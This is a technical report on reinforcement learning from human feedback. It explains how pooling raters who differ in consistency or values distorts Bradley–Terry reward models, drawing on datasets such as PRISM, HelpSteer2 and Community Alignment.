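# Differing human raters and reward learning for language models: what statistical models of rater rationality can and cannot fix

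## How do human comparisons become a reward for a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore need another measure of how good an answer is, which for most requests nobody knows how to write as a formula. But people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses many such choices to give each answer a number, called the reward, and then trains the model towards answers with a high reward.

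The early work was on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of these tasks, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some of the tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. About an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language, using summaries of Reddit posts, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size that had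 only learned to imitate human summaries.

### Collecting the choices

To build InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, which are strongly correlated and all come from the same person. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

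To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned language model and removed the last layer, which produces next-word predictions. They had the network take a prompt and an answer as input and output a single number instead. Training also requires a rule that connects these numbers to the raters' choices.

### From a reward gap to a probability

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, and one can derive it from a simple picture of choice. In random-utility theory, as Train (2009), in *Logit*, sets it out, the value of an option to the chooser has two parts: one that the researcher can model, and one that the researcher does not know and treats as random. For an answer $y_j$ to a prompt $x$, write

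$$U_j = r(x,y_j) + \varepsilon_j .$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\varepsilon_j$ is the random part. The rater picks $y_1$ when $U_1 > U_2$, which is equivalent to $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + \Delta$, where $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ is the reward gap.

Now suppose that the two random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If $\varepsilon_1$ happens to equal $t$, the rater picks $y_1$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, and substituting $s = e^{-t}$ on the way, gives

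$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(t+\Delta)\cdot 0}\, e^{-t}\, e^{-e^{-t}(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} .$$

The first exponential in the left-hand integral has exponent zero, so it equals 1. The result is the logistic function of the gap, $\sigma(\Delta)$. Nadarajah and Kotz, in *A Generalized Logistic Distribution*, treat it as well known that the difference of two independent Gumbel variables is logistic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same model in an older form, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. For example, an answer with strength 3 beats an answer with strength 1 three times out of four. Setting $p = e^r$ turns one form into the other.

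Other noise distributions would work in place of the Gumbel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that Gaussian noise gives a similar model, Thurstone's of 1927, and that people favour the logistic version for its fit to data and its convenience.

The meaning of the random part matters more. Christiano and colleagues meant it to represent human error, but thought the plain formula allowed for too little. Under the formula, mistakes vanish as the gap between the answers grows, whereas a real person sometimes presses the wrong button however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the probability of any choice at 95%. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each rater is deterministic but has a personal bias towards or against each answer, and choices look random only because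 the rater is drawn at random from a population. Both accounts can lead to the logistic formula, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the noise is carelessness or difference of opinion.

### The pooled likelihood

With a probability for each choice, fitting the reward model is a standard exercise in maximum likelihood. Let $y_i^+$ be the answer that the rater chose in comparison $i$, $y_i^-$ the one the rater passed over, and $\theta$ the weights of the network. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

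$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Apart from averaging and a change of sign, this is the objective used by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues. It has no term for who made each choice, so shuffling the raters' names across the data would not change $\ell$ or the fitted reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that conflicting choices are noisy observations of a common truth.

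Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and seven choose $y_1$. If the network can fit this pair independently of the others, the likelihood is highest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, so the reward gap $\Delta$ is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The fitted gap is the same whether all ten raters lean slightly towards $y_1$ and would each choose it seven times out of ten, or seven would always choose it and three never would.

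In practice, a pair rarely has ten raters. Sun and colleagues observe that in reward modelling an answer usually takes part in a single comparison, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons. They contrast this with a public arena where people compare chatbots, which had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model taking part in over 26,000 on average. A reward model can work with so few comparisons only because the network generalises from one answer to similar ones. Rankings such as those of Ouyang and colleagues provide more comparisons per answer, since each answer enters $K-1$ pairs, but a single rater supplies all the pairs in a ranking.

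The likelihood depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons within prompts cannot establish that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Researchers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the rewards so that the human-written demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

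### The rationality parameter

The derivation above also fixed the spread of the noise without comment. Let the spread vary, and the formula gains one number:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

This $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a rater who follows the formula Boltzmann-rational and calls $\beta$ an inverse temperature, a term from physics, where higher temperature means more disorder. In the random-utility model, each Gumbel term has variance $\pi^2/(6\beta^2)$ (EPFL course slides, which write $\mu$ for $\beta$), so doubling $\beta$ halves the standard deviation of the noise.

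| Rationality parameter | Chance of choosing the better answer, reward gap 1 | Chance of choosing the better answer, reward gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

A rater with a rationality value of zero chooses either answer with equal probability. Lang and colleagues allow only positive values, but the formula also makes sense for negative ones, where the rater tends to choose the answer with the lower reward, and does so more reliably as the gap in reward widens. The name "rationality" somewhat overstates what the value measures, which is how consistently a person's choices follow one particular reward function. A careful person with other priorities can get a low or negative value even if every choice they make fits those priorities.

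The pooled likelihood has no $\beta$ in it because it sets $\beta$ to 1 for everybody. This does not worsen the fit if all raters share the same $\beta$. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that only the product of the scale and the utility can be inferred from choices, so it is common to set the scale to 1 and let the utilities absorb it. For example, raters with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a true reward gap of 2 choose exactly like raters with a $\beta$ of 1 and a true gap of 1. If $\beta$ varies by rater, no single rescaling of the reward is correct for all of them.

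Lang and colleagues say that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice. They still use it as an optimistic assumption, and they expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad as those they derive from it.

### Putting the reward to use

In the final step of the standard pipeline the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, $\pi$. The usual objective is

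$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step and the KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the penalty $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with the rationality of raters.) Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust.

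The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

A reward gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a gap of 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the raters had been half as consistent, the pooled fit would have given a gap of 0.5, and the factor would be about 150. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward can grow large at this stage, as this calculation shows.

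Best-of-N selection saves the compute of further training by leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The model generates $N$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, because the purpose is to find the good ones. Correct ordering is enough for best-of-N, but not quite enough for the penalised objective, because the size of the gap between rewards determines how far the policy moves.

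Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the closed form above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over all possible answers and is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels from the difference between their rewards. This leaves a Bradley–Terry likelihood in which the language model's log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, serve as the reward. One can maximise it directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of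 text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But DPO does not address the problem of differing raters, because its likelihood still pools their choices.

### Human comparisons in current training

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF alongside two other methods. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. With rubrics, a language model judges the answer against a written list of criteria instead of giving an overall verdict. This extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. In the version *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes, each criterion has a positive weight, and the judge decides separately whether the answer meets it.

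Developers disclose little about how they mix these. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the kinds of text in the training corpus. Preferences therefore still play a part, but the phrase would also cover choices made by AI judges. Anthropic has said that Claude uses its constitution, a written statement of the values and conduct the company wants from the model, to produce synthetic training data that includes rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers right after the one on training data and process.

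## How much do raters differ, and in what ways?

A pooled reward model treats a split vote the same way whether some raters made a mistake or wanted something different. How much this matters depends on how real raters differ. One prompt in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, is a request for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo $n$. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an answer that proposes the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead.

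Raters could disagree about this answer for several reasons. Someone who knows no number theory may think it is good, which is a difference in competence. A mathematician who only skims the two answers may also choose it, which is a difference in attention. Two mathematicians who both spot the mistake may score the answer 1 and 2 out of 5 because they use the scale differently. If both answers were correct, one rater might prefer a two-line reply and another a full derivation. Neither would be mistaken, because they would differ only in values or taste.

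### Scores from 1,500 people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record such differences instead of averaging them away. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought a language model should behave. They then had six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community.

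Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that participants would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, and the participant scored two new replies from it at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and they told the models to stay within 50 words to keep length from influencing the scores. The dataset has 68,371 scored replies, each with a stable pseudonymous identifier for the rater.

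Participants in the survey mostly agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful. The average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants agreed much less on how much a model's alignment with their values mattered, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

No model satisfied a majority of participants in the conversations. In the US sample, participants would choose the most popular model over three others picked at random 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The ranking of models also changed with the group. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be sampling noise, since rankings also varied a good deal between random groups of 100 participants.

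PRISM has a major limitation for studying disagreement: participants wrote their own prompts, so there is normally one rater per prompt, and two people's scores can differ because they asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for prompts with the same meaning. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Individual differences persisted within such groups, but each participant drew their own set of models, so even these raters were generally not judging the same text.

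### Ten raters on one prompt

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose the best of four answers to each. The researchers picked three of the answers by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

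Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. For instance, someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss may want an answer that draws on their faith, or one that does not mention religion. In every country, preferences clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people clearly favored each of the four combinations of values. By contrast, the 21 language models tested gave English answers that were almost all secular and self-expressive, and that matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

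This makes agreement between raters hard to interpret, because raters can show that their values differ only if the answers they compare reflect different values. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. So raters in an ordinary dataset may agree partly because the answers are similar.

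The researchers used this way of generating answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. Most usefully for this report, 2,582 prompts have at least ten raters each. MultiPref, an older dataset of about 10,000 pairs, already had four raters for every pair, although Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which raters overlap on prompts.

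### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, raters compared two answers and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned those scores into preferences by subtraction, counting a difference of 1 as slight and of 2 or more as significant. They called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Raters significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

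Even a low error rate can produce figures like these. Suppose four raters all want the same answer and each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. At least two of them will then disagree on $1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4$, or 34%, of pairs. We therefore cannot tell from the number of divergent pairs whether raters hold different views.

The researchers therefore read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that their labels agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

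| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
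| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Style is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. When a request is ambiguous, raters with the same taste may disagree because they understood it differently. For example, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer describes such a server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. The figures for refusals depend heavily on the prompts, and MultiPref includes some from a dataset about harmful requests.

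Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. This is believable for length and format, but their method could hardly have led to another conclusion. The "errors" category in the table refers to errors in the answers, not mistakes by the raters. It covers both raters who missed an error through lack of competence or attention and raters who noticed it but made a value judgement that it was minor. There is no category for a rater who misread an answer or clicked in haste. The researchers assigned the causes themselves without asking the raters, and a pair with one long and one short answer would look like a disagreement about length even if a rater had just pressed the wrong button. The three labellers also agreed only moderately on the causes, scoring 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 on a scale where 1 is perfect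 agreement and 0 is chance.

### What a score of 70 means

Differences in the use of a scale are easier to measure, provided each rater has given several scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, fits a straight line for every PRISM participant:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji} .$$

Here $s_{ji}$ is the score rater $j$ gave to answer $i$, and $\hat r_i$ is the reward that a model trained on everyone's preferences gives that answer. The offset $\beta_j$ is the score the rater gives to an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. Suppose one rater has an offset of 50 and a slope of 20, and another has an offset of 60 and a slope of 10. Both give 70 to an answer with a reward of 1. For an answer with a reward of −1, the first gives 30 and the second gives 50.

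A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so Raj moves each rater's line towards the average line, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. For 1,394 participants, the typical error in predicting unseen scores was 23.3 points with this method and 25.5 with a single line for everybody, an improvement of 8.58%. This suggests that raters do use the slider differently, but correcting for it still leaves an error of about 23 points out of 100.

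Most of the improvement came from adjusting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. This favors methods based on comparisons, since a rater's offset cancels when one of their scores is subtracted from another. A positive slope also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it changes the apparent strength of the preference. Under the rule for HelpSteer2, a rater who gives 5 and 3 counts as having a significant preference and one who gives 4 and 3 counts as having a slight one, even if they feel equally strongly.

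A rater's slope depends on their values as well as on how they use the scale. The reward $\hat r$ reflects what PRISM participants liked on the whole, so a rater with unusual priorities will have a shallow slope even if they use the full width of the slider. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values between raters, and little of it to rating noise.

Knowing a rater's background helps little in predicting their offset or slope. Raj compared both with six characteristics, including age, region, education and political orientation. The only link that survived a correction for multiple tests was between gender and the offset, and gender explained 1.8% of the offset's variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) cites PRISM as an example of differing raters and lets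 the rationality parameter depend on information about the rater, such as age or gender. Raj's result is a reason to doubt that demographic information alone would capture how raters differ.

### Inattention and help from AI

An inattentive rater may develop a habit, such as choosing the second answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare the HelpSteer2 answers directly. The raters preferred the second answer 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have been fresher in raters' minds, or that stronger models may have written it more often. Showing each pair in both orders would separate these explanations. That test would still miss many careless raters, because someone who clicks at random favours neither position.

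Wang and colleagues also removed the option of calling two answers equally good, to stop raters from avoiding a decision. A forced choice makes people look harder at small differences, but it also makes disagreement harder to measure, because two attentive raters who both consider the answers equally good will pick different ones half the time.

A more direct check is to include a question that anyone who reads it will get right. Community Alignment used attention tests of this kind, a training phase, and human audits of the written explanations. An explanation is harder to fake than a click, unless the rater has a language model write it. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from doing this.

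*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, gives an idea of what would happen if raters also left the judging to a language model. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, who each talked to four models side by side, then scored and ranked the conversations. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the transcripts and a description of each participant's background and stated values, and asked it to rank the conversations as that person would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Yet across all participants, the four models' strengths, as estimated from the simulated rankings, correlated at 0.99 with those estimated from the human rankings.

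The raters in this experiment were openly simulated, so it did not measure how many people cheat. But it suggests that AI help would be hard to notice in the averages, even while erasing much of the difference between raters. When Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o hold the conversations, the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. If many raters consulted the same model, they would probably agree with each other more.

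### How closely raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as a weighted kappa, which allows for matches by luck and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\, E_{ab}} .$$

$O_{ab}$ is the share of cases in which one rater gives label $a$ and another gives label $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected if the labels were unrelated. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The following coefficients date from 2024 and are for ratings of answers from models that are now old.

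| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, all labels | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, without outlying labels and widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, also without near-ties | 0.878 |

The last two rows mainly show the effect of filtering. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest together, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, and then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero. If four raters answer −2, 2, 2 and 3, the procedure discards the −2 and records a clear preference for the second answer, with hardly any disagreement. The dissenting rater may have misread the answers or may have had a considered objection, but the published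 label is the same either way. High agreement in a cleaned dataset is therefore poor evidence that its raters thought alike, and raters can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

The raw coefficients have the opposite problem. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ chooses answer $y_1$ from a given pair, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities over all raters. Two raters picked at random make the same choice with probability

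$$\bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 ,$$

which depends only on the average. If every rater chooses $y_1$ seven times out of ten, two raters agree 58% of the time. If 70% of raters always choose $y_1$ and the other 30% never do, two raters also agree 58% of the time. Low agreement alone cannot reveal whether raters are careless or hold different views.

### The same rater, asked again

The two populations come apart when the same person judges the same pair twice. If the rater does not remember the first answer, the probability of repeating it, averaged over raters, is

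$$\bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i) .$$

If every rater has a 70% chance of choosing $y_1$, the variance between raters is zero and each rater repeats their own choice 58% of the time. If 70% of raters always choose $y_1$ and 30% never do, the variance is 0.21 and raters always repeat their choices. The difference between how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other therefore measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters and how much from each rater's own inconsistency.

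Asking raters to make the same comparison twice does not show why they differ. A rater who wrongly believes that the sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators will choose the answer that says so both times, just as reliably as a rater who prefers short answers will choose the shorter one. Each way of measuring raters has a similar limitation.

| Measurement | Can detect | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
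| Agreement between raters on a pair | That raters differ | Which source of difference is at work |
| Hard questions with a known answer | Lack of competence or attention | Which of the two is lacking |
| Easy attention tests | Raters who do not read | Whether those who pass read everything else |
| Pairs shown in both orders | Choice by position | Whether a rater clicks at random |
| The same pair asked again | Choices that change with the moment | Whether stable differences are errors or values |
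| Offset and slope for each rater | Use of the scale | Whether a shallow slope reflects different values |
| Answers chosen to differ in values | Differences in values | Whether a single odd choice was a slip |

PRISM-X provides a recent measure of self-consistency, although its participants did not answer the same question twice. They scored four conversations on a slider and also ranked them in the same session. When Kirk and colleagues converted each person's scores into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave, the favourite was the same 68.8% of the time. The average Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.57. Leaving ties aside, about 79% of pairs were in the same order. Carelessness, conversations of nearly equal quality and the change from a slider to a ranking may all have contributed to the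 mismatch. The short gap between the two judgements probably made people look more consistent than they would on another day.

Participants' stated preferences were steadier. In 2023 they had each written a description of good AI behaviour, and when shown it two years later, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, people may be inclined to stand by their own words, and 47% edited the text, though mostly in small ways.

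## What does a reward model learn when differing raters are pooled?

Pooling distorts the reward even when all raters want the same thing. Suppose that they share one reward and differ only in how consistently they follow it, so that rater $j$ has a rationality parameter $\beta_j$ of their own. Sun and colleagues use the same formula to simulate imperfect raters. If chance decides who judges each pair, the proportion of choices that go to the better answer is an average over raters:

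$$\bar p(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\sigma(\beta_j \Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap. A pooled model that can fit each pair separately settles on the gap that predicts this proportion, $\hat\Delta = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$.

In one example, a careful rater has a rationality parameter of 3, a rater who clicks at random has a parameter of 0, and each makes half the choices.

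| True gap | Careful rater picks the better answer | Random rater picks it | Pooled proportion | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.5 | 0.537 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 1.10 |

The third true gap is three times the second, but the fitted gap is only 13% larger. The random rater picks the worse answer half the time however bad it is, so the pooled proportion can't exceed 75% and the fitted gap can't exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Two raters with a parameter of 1.5 each would have produced fitted gaps of 1.5 and 4.5, which have the right ratio. Raj remarks that pooling fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. In this example no single parameter describes the average rater, who would need 0.98 for the gap of 1 and 0.37 for the gap of 3.

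Pooled choices are harder to fit when a prompt has three answers, because the reward gap between the first and last must equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the pooled choices imply gaps of 0.98 and 1.10 between neighbours, but only 1.10 between the extremes. No set of rewards fits all three gaps. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best compromise has gaps of 0.68 and 0.79 between neighbours.

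People can differ greatly in consistency, at least in perception. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known and everyone had the same right answer. The participants' slopes, which play the role of $\beta$, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70.

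Pooling still preserves the order of the answers. Each $\sigma(\beta_j\Delta)$ rises with the reward gap $\Delta$ if $\beta_j$ is positive and stays flat if it is zero, so the average rises too. An answer with a higher reward therefore wins more often against every opponent and has a higher average win rate. When all pairs come up equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by that win rate (see the Borda count theorem below).

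The argument can fail when some raters have negative parameters. If 60% of raters have a parameter of 0.5 and 40% have a parameter of −3, raters choose the better answer only 39% of the time when the gap between the answers is 1, but 60% of the time when it is 10. The pooled model then ranks the worse answer higher when the gap is small, but ranks the answers correctly when the gap is large.

### When careful raters see different questions

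A company might send programming questions to programmers and poetry prompts to any available rater. If the programmers have a rationality parameter of 3 and the poetry raters 0.5, a true reward gap of 1 between two responses becomes a fitted gap of 3 in programming and 0.5 in poetry. The fitted rewards still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, but someone reading them would wrongly conclude that people have only weak preferences between poems.

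Xing separates two reasons for a nearly even vote. A comparison can be "hard because close", when the answers are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", when one is much better but raters would need to work to notice. The pooled model fits a small reward gap in both cases. The second case is the worrying one for safety, because the fault in a subtly misleading answer takes effort to find.

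Pooling can also put answers in the wrong order if the careful raters judge only some of the pairs within a prompt. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters pay close attention only when they compare B with C. In one version, 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. Every majority is correct, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Xing attributes the uneven results to attention that varies from pair to pair, but the arithmetic is the same if the B–C pair happens to go to the careful raters. A model that estimates each rater's noise, like the one with signed parameters in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), could in principle correct the error when it comes from differences between raters.

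### Where the spacing matters

Distorted spacing between rewards doesn't harm best-of-N selection, which uses only their order, but it does affect policy training. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 1, true gaps of 1 and 3 would multiply the odds of the better answer by 2.7 and 20. The gaps fitted to the pooled data from the careful and random raters multiply them by 2.7 and 3.0, so training favors a large improvement only slightly more than a modest one. The developer can lower $\lambda$ until the larger gap again multiplies the odds by 20, but the smaller gap then multiplies them by 14 instead of 2.7.

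Adding rewards together is riskier, because it can change which answer wins. Suppose an answer is better than its rival by 3 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on safety, so it should win by 1. If the careful and the random rater label helpfulness, and raters with a parameter of 1 label safety, the fitted gaps are 1.10 and −2, so the answer loses by 0.90.

Pooling also makes confidence estimates less useful. For a true gap of 3, the pooled model predicts a 75% chance that the better answer is chosen. That is correct for the next choice from this mixed pool, but a careful rater would choose the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who sends every comparison below 80% to an expert would therefore pay for many expert opinions on questions that are clear to a careful rater.

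### Pooling as an election

Raters may also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and the random lapses that make a person inconsistent, so the paper's analysis covers both noise and disagreement.

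Write $p(a,b)$ for the proportion of choices that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of $a$ among $n$ answers is its average win rate,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where an answer counts as a tie, or one half, against itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward puts $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model free to give every answer any number. They also need the best fit to be finite, which a small penalty on large rewards ensures.

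The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in the reward of any one answer leaves the likelihood unchanged to first order. Setting that derivative to zero (and leaving out the penalty) gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

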